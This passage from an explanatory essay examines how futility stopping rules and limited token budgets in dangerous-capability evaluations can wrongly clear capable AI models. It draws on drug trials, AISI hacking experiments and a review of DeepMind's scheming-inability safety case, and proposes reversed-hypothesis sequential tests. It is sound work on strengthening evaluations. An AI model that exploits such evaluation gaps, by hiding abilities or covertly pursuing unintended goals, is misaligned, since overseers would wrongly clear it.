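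Evaluators often have fewer tests for the most severe dangers. If k drops to 0.1 for levels above 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40%. Testing four times as thoroughly below level 6, without changing the tests at higher levels, brings it back to about 10%. But if the threshold is among the poorly tested levels, that chance exceeds 80% however thorough the earlier tests were.

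Stopping early has the same effect as a lower detection rate. If stopping halfway cuts the detection rate k from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance of a miss rises from 8% to 29%. If evaluators leave the hardest tests until last, stopping early skips the tests that would have detected the most severe dangers, and their report looks the same as it would if those dangers did not exist.

The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues say some of their assumptions, including a single scale for all dangers, are strong and unlikely to hold in practice. They also found it hard to work out detection rates from the published results of evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. A developer therefore can't use the model to calculate its own chance of a miss, but can use it to check whether its tests continue well beyond the threshold.

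### Claiming absence under stated conditions

Evaluators can respond to all this by making weaker claims. In the discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a participant who wrote an essay on evaluations concedes that strict guarantees against future elicitation methods are not achievable. But evaluators could estimate a range for the model's ability, and the developer could treat the model differently if the top of the range crossed an agreed threshold.

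For the simulated network, a limited claim might read: "Five independent teams, each with three people, £50,000 and four weeks, failed to break in using prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. The same procedure succeeded with nine of ten positive controls. We will repeat the test in six months, or sooner if someone publishes a substantially better scaffold." A reader can check each part of this claim, though it clearly doesn't prove that the model can never break in.

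The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, already calls for some of these details. It defines elicitation as measuring the full range of capabilities that people can "likely" attain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must match their methods to the abilities of potential attackers and to the model's expected use.

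The code's glossary describes one kind of attacker as the equivalent of ten experienced security professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, which is enough detail to build a test around. Company policies can be vaguer. Stelling and colleagues gave one company a score of 75% for matching its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, but wanted it to state what those resources were.

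The code also treats claims of absence as temporary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a full risk assessment before release and another when certain conditions are met. In between, developers run lighter tests at chosen trigger points, such as a set date or an increase in the computing available to users.

An evaluation that stops early may not support even a limited claim. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which concerns online content moderation, recommends three possible verdicts: a finding, no finding, and uninformative. It recommends fixing the line between the last two before anyone extracts the data. In a capability evaluation, a futility stop with no positive control would usually be uninformative. The evaluators could still stop to save money, but the developer could not cite the result as a reason to release the model.

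### Whether a limited claim can justify a release

A limited claim helps with a release decision only if its conditions still hold after release. One difficulty is that deployment can involve far more attempts than testing. Angell and colleagues calculate that a harm occurring once in a million queries would happen about once a day on a service that receives a million queries a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, evaluators would need about three million independent attempts in a row without the harm. For rare harms on a popular service, the developer therefore needs monitoring or limits on use as well as a null result.

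The system may also change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an unusually explicit claim of absence. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and praised its clarity, but they could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and scaffolds. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

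The reviewers also asked how long the claim would remain valid. Some of the abilities, such as a model's awareness of its situation, make the model more useful, so the developer was probably already improving them. The reviewers wanted the case to explain what observations would invalidate it.

Even a correct finding of absence may concern the wrong ability. Google DeepMind assumed that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm under normal oversight. The reviewers responded with two accidents that people caused without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A developer who argues that an AI is safe because it lacks an ability has to show that the harm requires that ability.

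An evaluation has to establish less when developers also rely on other protections. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on Google DeepMind's case and lists objections to it, including that tools and memory might add abilities the tested model lacked. Many of these objections would defeat a case that rested on inability alone. They matter less in the new version, which relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards, and the paper finds a strong case for dropping the inability argument altogether.

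For a model that stays on the developer's servers, a limited claim can reasonably be part of the case for release, because the developer can cap the number of attempts and repeat the tests. Redwood considers periodic retesting workable as long as the software remains secure.

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer enforce the claim's conditions. Redwood doubts that any red team could substitute for "the entirety of the ML research community". A null result may still show that publication would be safe against amateurs using today's methods, but the developer cannot release the weights only to them.

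## How often a stop for futility proves wrong

Evaluators can safely use futility rules if the rules almost never stop a study that would have found something, even when missing a dangerous capability is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. The savings are not worth having if such mistakes are common. Decades of finished medical trials provide evidence of how often they happen, as do comparable experiments that AI evaluators published in 2026.

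The 20% conditional power rule in the earlier example stopped 9.2% of working drugs. The share of its stops that are mistakes is a different figure, which also depends on how many of the drugs tested work. The rule stops 83% of useless drugs, so if one drug in ten works, only about 1% of its stops are mistakes. If half of the drugs work, 10% are mistakes, and if nine in ten work, 50% are. A company testing drugs that are unlikely to work can therefore trust a stop much more than evaluators can when their model very probably has the ability they are testing for.

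### The aducanumab trials

The best-known disputed futility stop in medicine concerns aducanumab, an antibody that Biogen developed for Alzheimer's disease. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In 2015 Biogen began two essentially identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which enrolled 3,285 patients in 20 countries. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo, and researchers measured how far their thinking and everyday functioning had declined after 78 weeks.

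According to Gallo and Roychoudhury, Biogen had planned to check each trial for futility once about half its patients had reached week 78, and could stop a trial if its conditional power was below 20%. To calculate that power, Biogen's statisticians assumed that the remaining patients would show the average effect across both trials. This was sensible because both trials tested the same drug, and chance distorts an average less when it covers more patients.

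In the interim data from December 2018, patients on the high dose did 18% better than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 15% worse in ENGAGE. The pooled calculation gave a conditional power of 12% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE. Both were below 20%, so the monitoring committee recommended stopping, and Biogen announced in March 2019 that it was ending both trials.

More results had come in by then. When Biogen analysed them, the advantage in EMERGE had grown to 22% and the disadvantage in ENGAGE had shrunk to 2%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for a new calculation of conditional power that used each trial's own effect. The result stayed at 0% for ENGAGE but rose to 59% for EMERGE. At a meeting in June 2019, the FDA said "it would have been more appropriate if futility had not been declared".

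The gap between 12% and 59% comes entirely from the assumption about the remaining patients. If the interim look came exactly halfway, 59% corresponds to a z-value of about 1.5, well above the 0.97 at which the rule in the earlier example stops a trial. If that trend had continued, the final z would have averaged about 2.1, enough to succeed. The pooled calculation averaged an 18% gain with a 15% loss, so it assumed that aducanumab would do almost nothing for the rest of EMERGE's patients, which lowers the projected final z to about 1.1.

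Gallo and Roychoudhury worked out how often a 20% rule would wrongly reach its boundary at a halfway look, in a trial where the drug works as well as hoped:

| Design | Chance of wrongly reaching the boundary |
|---|---|
| One trial, using its own interim effect | 9.2% |
| Two trials with pooled effects, and the drug works in both | 4.6% |
| Two trials with pooled effects, and the drug works in only one | 17% |

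Pooling halves the risk if the two trials share an effect and nearly doubles it if they don't. The committee could see at the interim look that the results differed, and Gallo and Roychoudhury think this kind of ambiguity could justify collecting more data. They add that they lack the committee's full information and cannot judge its decision definitively.

The treatment had changed too. According to *Aducanumab Trials Emerge But Don't Engage* (Schneider, 2022), Biogen amended the trials partway through to let carriers of the APOE4 gene variant, about 70% of the patients, receive 10 mg per kilogram instead of 6. The new dosing reached more patients in EMERGE than in ENGAGE. The early results therefore came partly from a lower dose than later patients received.

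### Was the stop a mistake?

Biogen's final analysis of EMERGE showed a statistically significant benefit for the high dose. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, an effect the agency considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The European Medicines Agency rejected the drug.

Schneider, an Alzheimer's researcher, thinks the trials give no good evidence that aducanumab helps anyone. High-dose patients in EMERGE declined 0.39 points less than the placebo group on an 18-point scale. But EMERGE's placebo group declined by 1.74 points and ENGAGE's by 1.56, a difference equal to nearly half of the drug's apparent advantage. Brain swelling or bleeding affected 35% to 40% of patients, which may have revealed who was taking the drug. With two doses and two trials to choose from, the chance of a false positive could also have been almost 10%.

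This makes aducanumab a contested false negative. Conditional power is the estimated probability that a trial will reach statistical significance, so a futility rule can wrongly stop a trial that would have succeeded even if the drug doesn't work. EMERGE might well have succeeded if it had continued, but its halfway results could also have come from a lucky trial of a useless drug.

The stop also made the dispute harder to settle. Gallo and Roychoudhury note that completing the trials might have given more convincing answers, but by the time Biogen changed its mind it was too late to resume them. The FDA made its approval conditional on another, similar trial.

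### Applying futility rules to finished trials

A single case cannot show how often stopping for futility is wrong, so several groups of researchers have checked which completed trials a futility rule would have stopped.

Sully, Julious and Nicholl (2014), in *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials*, did this for 33 British trials that recruited patients between 2002 and 2008. The table shows their counts, with success defined as a statistically significant result. The totals are smaller in the lower rows because some trials never recruited that many patients.

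| Share of planned patients at the look | Successful trials stopped (20% or 30% boundary) | Unsuccessful trials stopped, 20% boundary | Unsuccessful trials stopped, 30% boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 60% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| 70% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| 75% | 0 of 4 | 7 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| 80% | 0 of 4 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| 90% | 0 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

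A more aggressive 40% boundary would have stopped one of the six successful trials at the 60% look. With the 30% boundary and a look at 75%, the rule would have spared 807 patients across all the trials.

The column of zeros is weak evidence that wrong stops are rare. With only four successful trials at the 75% look, the true rate of wrong stops could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Sully and colleagues also had only each trial's final results, so they simulated 50,000 versions of each trial from those results and averaged the conditional power. Averaging removes the unlucky first halves that cause most wrong stops. They also assumed that the remaining patients would show the effect the designers had hoped for, which makes stopping as unlikely as possible.

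*Comparison of futility monitoring guidelines using completed phase III oncology trials* applied several kinds of rule to the actual event histories of 52 cancer trials. None would have stopped a trial that ended positively. The paper still describes conditional power rules as too aggressive in the second half of a trial, because they may stop it even when the treatment has a worthwhile effect.

Edwards, Walters and Julious (2023), in *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials*, came closest to reproducing what a committee would have seen. They obtained patient-level data for 21 outcomes from 14 trials and recalculated conditional power after every patient, in the order they had joined. They used a boundary of 10%, a stricter threshold for stopping than Biogen's.

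If futility had been judged by assuming that the current trend would continue, almost all the trials that ended with a significant result would have stopped at some point before 30% of the data were in. One would have stopped even at 60%. In CASPER Plus, a trial of care for older people with depression, conditional power under this assumption started at zero and rose to 100% by about the 430th of 485 patients. The trial ended with a clear benefit.

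Assuming the hoped-for effect instead largely avoids these mistakes but saves little, because only one of the unsuccessful trials would have fallen below the boundary by halfway. As a compromise, Edwards and colleagues suggest assuming an effect near the optimistic end of the range consistent with the interim data. No trial with a significant result would then have stopped when a quarter of its data were in.

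Treatments that work, but less well than hoped, are more likely to be stopped wrongly. *Stopping clinical trials early for futility* reanalysed ten cancer trials and found that a futility rule could have stopped all four trials of moderately effective treatments at some point, although all four eventually showed a worthwhile benefit. The 20% rule from the earlier example would stop about 43% of drugs that work half as well as hoped. Such drugs are common. Edwards and colleagues cite a review of 107 British trials in which the median effect was little more than a third of the median target.

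All of these studies include only trials that finished, so they leave out any trial that a committee wrongly stopped. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) covers 52 trials that researchers actually stopped for futility. Conditional power was usually low where Walter and colleagues could calculate it, so they think most of the stops were probably reasonable. But 30 of the 52 trials had not defined a stopping rule in advance. A few still had a fairly high chance of success if the drug worked as hoped, and nobody knows what they would have found.

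The error rate of a futility rule therefore depends on when the interim analysis takes place and what it assumes about the remaining data. A late analysis with a generous assumption rarely stops a trial that would have succeeded, but an early one that assumes the current trend will continue can stop most such trials.

### Hacking tasks that models solve late

Unlike trial committees, AI evaluators can let a test run far past the point where they would normally stop and see what they would have missed.

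In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each gave models a selection of their private hacking tasks and a much larger budget than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's software condensed the earlier parts of each attempt so the model could keep track of a long history.

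The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do those tasks. Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so there was no obvious point to stop.

Stopping earlier would have saved little on each attempt, since a run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The total cost grows because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

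The effect is stronger on longer tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The best model averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and the best single run reached step 22. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

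Later models finished the attack, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none did so with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI now estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from 14 in the earlier paper.

The same article shows that the token budget can change the overall verdict. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which here means the length of hacking task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer with a danger threshold of 8 hours would have wrongly cleared such a model if it had tested only with the smaller budget.

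### Where extra computing made little difference

On some tests, stopping early would have made almost no difference. HealthBench grades a model's replies in medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million, scores barely rose, because all six models had levelled off within the usual limit. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and a model giving medical advice has no such check.

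Even this plateau partly reflects how the researchers ran the test. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, which is itself a futility rule. This rule ended nearly every HealthBench attempt, so the models rarely used their full 10 million tokens. When the researchers divided the same total budget among ten fresh attempts, the share of conversations with at least one answer scoring above the median rose from 50% to 78%. A model that has settled on one answer may still find a better one if it starts again.

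Older models also gained less from larger budgets. AISI and Irregular write that, until late 2025, many models got stuck early, and more tokens mostly just raised the cost. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off sooner than most of the newer ones. This is evidence that early stops can be safe, but only for models like those. An evaluator who had checked a 10-million-token limit against the models of early 2025 might have found few mistakes, and then used it on newer models that often succeed after that point.

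The small gains that McFadyen and colleagues found on software tasks need a similar qualification. Their comparison on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, began at 16 million tokens. Scores had levelled off by then, but that budget is larger than many evaluators use. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on SWE-Bench Pro and another software benchmark.

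A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On the 32-step network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving because it seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, did so because it was already completing most of the steps. A rule based only on whether progress has stalled would treat the two models alike.

### Early results as a guide to later ones

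Biogen's rule and a 10-million-token limit went wrong in a similar way. Biogen assumed that the remaining patients in EMERGE would respond like the average patient so far in both trials. An evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens assumes that the next 40 million will be no more productive than the first 10 million. There was reason to doubt both assumptions beforehand, because Biogen had changed the dose and long tasks take a lot of work before success is possible.

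The assumption is even less reliable in the evaluation. Each patient in a trial provides a little information about the drug, so weak results in the first half make success less likely. But a model attacking a large network may use millions of tokens exploring it, and at that stage a capable model and an incapable one can both show no measurable progress.

If even a capable model needs at least 30 million tokens to succeed, capable and incapable models will both certainly fail at 10 million. Kaur's likelihood ratio is then 1, so the null result does not change the odds of danger. Repeating the 10-million-token attempt five times uses as much computing as one attempt of 50 million, but the combined likelihood ratio is still 1.

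Evaluators can roughly predict how many tokens a task needs. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens required grew with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a 20-hour task needs about 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If the one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, the 20-hour task takes between 16 million and 40 million, which fits the 30 million that AISI observed. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI expects it to shift as models improve.

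AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", below which a failure is weak evidence about a model's ability. It checks whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder as the budget grows. This works better for a range of tasks than for a single one. On a single pass-or-fail task, the score stays at zero until the first success, which looks like a plateau. Evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring intermediate steps, as AISI does with its 32-step attack, or by including similar tasks of increasing length.

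### From these curves to a false-absence rate

AISI's 8% is a share of all the tasks, including those that no model solved, so it is not the false-absence rate of a 10-million-token limit. That rate counts only cases where the ability is present. The limit would have missed 10% of what the models could do if they eventually solved 80% of the tasks, and 20% if they solved 40%.

Both figures are probably too low, because a task counts as beyond a model's ability if the model can't solve it within 50 million tokens, even if it could with 100 million tokens, a better scaffold or fine-tuning. Including such tasks would increase both the number of misses and the number of abilities present, which always raises the rate.

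The rate also depends heavily on the task. For the network attack, a 10-million-token limit has a false-absence rate of 100% among the models that AISI saw complete the attack. For HealthBench scores from a single long attempt, the rate is close to zero. An average over both would not help anyone decide about a particular danger.

Finally, a fixed limit is a crude futility rule. Real evaluators would look at the model's progress and might stop only if it had completed no new step in the last 10 million tokens. AISI's curves average over many attempts, so they cannot show how often such a rule would have ended an attempt that was about to succeed. Finding out requires applying the rule to the individual attempts, as Edwards and colleagues did with individual patients.

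An experiment to measure the rate could work as follows:

1. The evaluators write down the exact stopping rule before they begin.
2. They choose positive controls for the dangerous task or a close equivalent.
3. They run every campaign to the end of a very large budget, whatever the rule recommends, and record when each success comes.
4. They go back through the records and count how many of the controls the rule would have declared incapable.
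5. They do the same with models that lack the ability, to see how much work the rule saves.

If the rule missed none of 59 independent controls, we could be 95% confident that its false-absence rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 controls, again with no misses. Five attempts by one model at one task would not count as five independent controls.

AISI could start by applying a few candidate rules to data it already has. The hacking results that McFadyen and colleagues analysed cover ten models, 71 tasks and five attempts at each, or about 3,550 attempts with up to 50 million tokens. This would take little work, but AISI does not appear to have published such an analysis. The results would show only how the rules perform when evaluators add more tokens. A campaign that moves from prompts to scaffolds to fine-tuning takes weeks of staff time, so running 59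 of them would be expensive.

Evaluators who use a futility rule could check it by finishing a random sample of the campaigns it stops. Suppose the rule stops 150 campaigns, the evaluators finish 30 of them, and three of the 30 find the capability. Then about 10% of the stops were mistakes, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 27%. At 10%, the rule missed about 15 capable models across all 150 campaigns. If the campaigns it didn't stop found the capability in 45 other models, the rule missed 15 of 60 capable models, a false-absence rate of 25%.

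## Which boundaries follow from the reversed costs

A rule that misses a quarter of capable models is unusable if missing one is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. Evaluators could move the futility boundary until it stops almost no capable models, but they also have to change what the evaluation sets out to prove, because most misses in a trial-style design happen at the final analysis. No published evaluation appears to use the boundaries worked out below, so figures without a source are new calculations from standard formulas.

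### Moving the halfway boundary

The drug trial in the running example stops at the halfway look if z is below 0.97. The table shows what happens to the same trial as the boundary moves down. "Capable" means a drug that works as hoped or a model that has the capability, and "incapable" means a useless drug or a model without the capability.

| Capable cases wrongly stopped | Boundary (z) | Lead over placebo at the boundary | Incapable cases stopped | Data saved on an average incapable case |
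|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 0.97 | 4.2 points | 83% | 42% |
| 2.5% | 0.33 | 1.5 points | 63% | 32% |
| 1% | −0.03 | −0.1 points | 49% | 24% |
| 0.1% | −0.80 | −3.5 points | 21% | 11% |

In the last row, the committee stops the trial only if patients on the drug are doing 3.5 points worse than those on placebo. An evaluator using that boundary would stop only when a model did clearly worse than the average incapable model. About a fifth of incapable models do that poorly by chance, so the look still saves about a quarter of what the original rule saves.

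Tightening this boundary alone adds little protection. If testing wrongly stops at the halfway look for 1% of capable models and the final threshold stays at 1.96, the study still misses about 10.2% of them, because 10% would fall short at the end anyway.

The final threshold must therefore be lower too. For a loss ratio of 10, Grieve's formula gives a threshold of 0.91, at which the final analysis alone misses 1% of capable models. Adding the halfway boundary that wrongly stops 1% would raise the total missed to about 1.7%, while adding the stricter one, which wrongly stops 0.1%, would raise it to only about 1.05%. With either boundary, the study wrongly flags about 18% of incapable models as capable.

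Evaluators who find an 18% false alarm rate too high can collect more data. With 1.75 times as much data as the full original study, a final threshold of 1.96 misses 1% of capable models and gives the usual 2.5% false alarm rate. A halfway boundary that wrongly stops testing for 0.1% of capable models then stops it for 48% of incapable ones, because the halfway look comes after 87% as much data as the full original study. On average, an incapable model would use 1.33 times the original study's data, more than twice the 0.58 times it would use under the 20% rule.

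### Making absence the claim that needs proof

All of these designs still start by assuming that the capability is absent and look for evidence against that assumption. Statisticians therefore control false alarms more strictly than any other error, and an evaluation too small to detect anything leaves the assumption in place.

Evaluators can reverse the null hypothesis, so that it assumes the model has the capability and succeeds at or above a stated rate, such as one in 100 attempts. They then declare the capability absent only if such a model would be unlikely to produce the observed results. Wrongly declaring the capability absent becomes the Type I error, which the test limits directly, and an evaluation with too few attempts cannot rule the capability out.

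Wildlife scientists already test for absence this way. In *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance*, Heisey, Jennelle and colleagues (2014) consider chronic wasting disease in deer. Their null hypothesis is that the share of infected animals is at or above a threshold, because the burden of proof should rest on whoever declares an area free of the disease. They also call "freedom from disease" a misnomer, because it normally means that infection is below the threshold, and only testing every animal could show that there is none. Evaluators cannot test every possible prompt, so they too can only claim that a rate is low.

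The stated rate matters as much as the permitted error. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* examines when Nigeria could have declared itself free of wild polio. The researchers deliberately chose a low threshold for infection, partly because nobody knew how little infection would keep the virus circulating and partly because declaring elimination too soon would do so much harm.

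Evaluators could choose which success rate to rule out based on how many attempts an attacker can make. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 10%, evaluators would have to rule out rates of about 0.105% and above. With a 5% chance of a false absence, this requires about 2,840 attempts without a success, compared with 299 for a rate of 1%. People who worry most about false absences would probably object that this is still too lenient, since a government could make far more than 100 attempts.

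A single success does not show that a model's success rate is above the threshold. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens* explains that if every test is negative, scientists can conclude that infection is below the threshold, but one positive does not show that it is above. Similarly, a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299. An evaluator who sees one success in 299 attempts can therefore neither rule out a rate of 1% nor establish it. The success does show that the model can do the task, and for some dangers that is enough to justify safeguards.

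In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) apply the reversed hypothesis to AI. They derive exact tests of whether a model's success rate is below a safety threshold and use them to check published evaluations. They find that several widely cited reports of a missing capability are statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

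For example, a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 100 attempts in an evaluation 37% of the time. No result from 100 attempts could therefore support a claim, at the usual 5% level, that the rate is below 1%. The evaluators could have calculated this before the first attempt.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the tests. With ten capabilities and a total permitted error of 5%, each test may have a false-absence rate of only 0.5%, so it needs 528 attempts without a success.

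That correction makes sense if the developer chooses safeguards separately for each capability, because a model with all ten would have ten chances of being wrongly cleared. It is unnecessary if the developer restricts the whole model whenever any one capability can't be ruled out. A dangerous model then avoids restriction only if a test wrongly rules out a capability it has, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other tests it takes.

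### How looks use up the permitted error

Call an attempt clean if the capability does not appear. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the error rate of a rule that declares absence after n clean attempts in a row. If the stated rate is ε, a model at that rate passes with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1% and n at 299, this is just under 5%, and Kaur gives the same sample size.

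If evaluators add a look after 100 attempts and may declare absence there when all 100 are clean, the false-absence rate rises to 37%. Any model that would have passed all 299 attempts also passes the first 100, so the remaining 199 no longer affect the error rate, which is the same as if only 100 attempts had been planned.

Drug companies divide their permitted false negatives across several looks, and evaluators can do the same with false absences, but the first look has to come late. If the total is 5% and half of it goes to the first look, evaluators need 368 clean attempts to declare absence there. If they have seen exactly one success by then, they can continue and declare absence if no second success appears by attempt 497. A model with a 1% success rate passes at one look or the other 5.0% of the time. A model with no successes needs 69 more attempts than under the simple rule, but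 a nearly harmless model that succeeds once by luck can still pass.

Evaluators who can run only 100 attempts, fix that number in advance and see no successes can still say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 3%. If they decide when to stop by watching the results, the usual confidence interval no longer holds in general, and they need a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid whenever they stop.

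Repeating a whole test also uses up part of the allowed chance of error. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 emergencies, which required 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed, engineers would fix the fault and test it again. One proposal was to keep the same requirement for each new test and ignore the earlier failure.

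Littlewood and Wright object that software will eventually pass such a test if the company repeats it often enough, even if nobody fixes anything. Their own rule counts earlier failures against the software. After a failure in the 1,000th emergency, the repaired software has to handle another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the original test required, and after a failure in the first emergency it has to handle 6,634.

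An AI developer is in a similar position if it retrains a model to remove a dangerous ability and then asks for a new evaluation. If the retraining does nothing and the success rate stays at exactly 1%, the model has about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 separate tests of 299 attempts. Evaluators should therefore make each retest longer, unless they have good evidence that the retraining removed the ability rather than hiding it.

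### Wald's test with the errors reversed

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War. The test checks the evidence after every observation. Shim (2025) explains in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* that it began as quality control for the war effort and is now common in clinical trials, manufacturing and online experiments.

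To use it here, evaluators choose a success rate that would be dangerous and a lower one that would be acceptable, for example 1% and 0.1%. After each attempt they calculate

Λ = (probability of the results at a 1% rate) / (probability of the results at a 0.1% rate)

Λ starts at 1. A clean attempt multiplies it by 0.990/0.999, which lowers it by about 0.9%. A success multiplies it by 10. The evaluators declare the capability absent if Λ falls to β/(1 − α), declare it present if Λ rises to (1 − β)/α, and otherwise make another attempt. Here β is the permitted false-absence rate and α is the permitted false-alarm rate.

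| | Errors as in a drug trial | Errors reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted false absences | 10% | 1% |
| Permitted false alarms | 2.5% | 10% |
| Declare absent when Λ falls to | 0.103 | 0.011 |
| Declare present when Λ rises to | 36 | 9.9 |
| Clean attempts needed to declare absent | 252 | 498 |
| Two successes mean "present" if both come within | 114 attempts | 257 attempts |

Reversing the errors roughly doubles the number of clean attempts needed to clear a model. It also means the test can end much sooner with a finding that the capability is present. If the first attempt succeeds, Λ jumps to 10 and the test ends. A success on the second attempt also ends it, but after that a single success isn't enough, because the clean attempts have already lowered Λ. Cancelling one success takes about 254 further clean attempts, so a model that succeeds once along the way needs about 752 clean attempts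 in all.

Wald's formulas are approximations. In the reversed test, the actual false-absence rate is about 1.1%, slightly above the 1% target. The false alarm rate is only about 4%, because a success usually carries Λ well past the boundary.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi base their sequential procedure on Wald's test and report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. The example here gives a similar reduction. A fixed-length test that keeps false absences to 1% and false alarms to 10% takes 838 attempts and declares absence if there are two or fewer successes. Wald's test ends after 498 attempts, 41% fewer, if the model never succeeds. At a success rate of one in 1,000, it takes about 620 attempts on average, about a quarter fewer than the fixed-length test.

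A higher loss ratio adds surprisingly little testing. With even prior odds, Kaur's rule allows a verdict of absence at L = 100 when Λ is 0.01 or less, which takes 509 clean attempts. At L = 1,000 it takes 764. Making a false absence ten times as bad thus adds 255 clean attempts, the same number that one observed success would add. The same rule required 915 and 1,372 attempts earlier, when the acceptable model succeeded half as often as the dangerous one. It requires fewer here because the acceptable model succeeds only a tenth as often.

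The choice of 0.1% as the acceptable rate also leaves a gap between the acceptable and dangerous rates. A model that succeeds once in 250 attempts falls in this gap, and the test could reasonably return either verdict. Wald proved that the test will eventually end, but it takes longest for models in this range. If evaluators consider such a model dangerous, they should lower both rates. Testing for 0.1% against 0.01% takes about 5,000 clean attempts.

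Supporters of early stopping will object to the extra testing, and the strength of their objection depends on what each attempt costs. AISI's hacking attempts with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so running 498 attempts instead of 252 would raise the total from about $2,500 to about $5,000. A developer could hardly refuse to spend another $2,500 to test for a serious danger.

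Evaluators cannot repeat a month-long expert campaign 498 times, so they should state the null hypothesis as a detection rate measured on positive controls. If the procedure finds the capability in 90% of capable models, the false-absence rate is 10% after one failed campaign and 1% after two independent failures.

Those figures hold only if the evaluators know the detection rate exactly. Heisey and colleagues warn about a similar mistake in testing deer for disease. Sampling the animals most likely to be infected can save a lot of work, but scientists who treat rough estimates of that risk as exact become overconfident that an area is free of disease. An evaluator who has found the capability in nine of ten controls can be 95% confident only that the detection rate is above about 61%. At 61%, two failed campaigns leave a false-absence rate of about 15%, and it takes five failed campaigns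 to reduce that rate to 1%. Running more controls first may take less work than running more campaigns.

### Which boundary people may override

A drug trial's committee can usually ignore a futility boundary safely, because the trial is designed to stay within the permitted false positive rate even if it continues past that boundary. In an evaluation with the errors reversed, ignoring a boundary is safe only if it would not produce more false absences.

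Continuing to test after a verdict of "absent" can reduce the chance of clearing a capable model but cannot increase it, provided that later successes count. Suppose a model with a 1% success rate fails 498 attempts in a row, as about one in 150 such models would. Another 498 attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. The evaluators can therefore continue for any reason, including a hunch, as long as they agree to withdraw the verdict if the new results no longer support it. However, continuing does increase false alarms.

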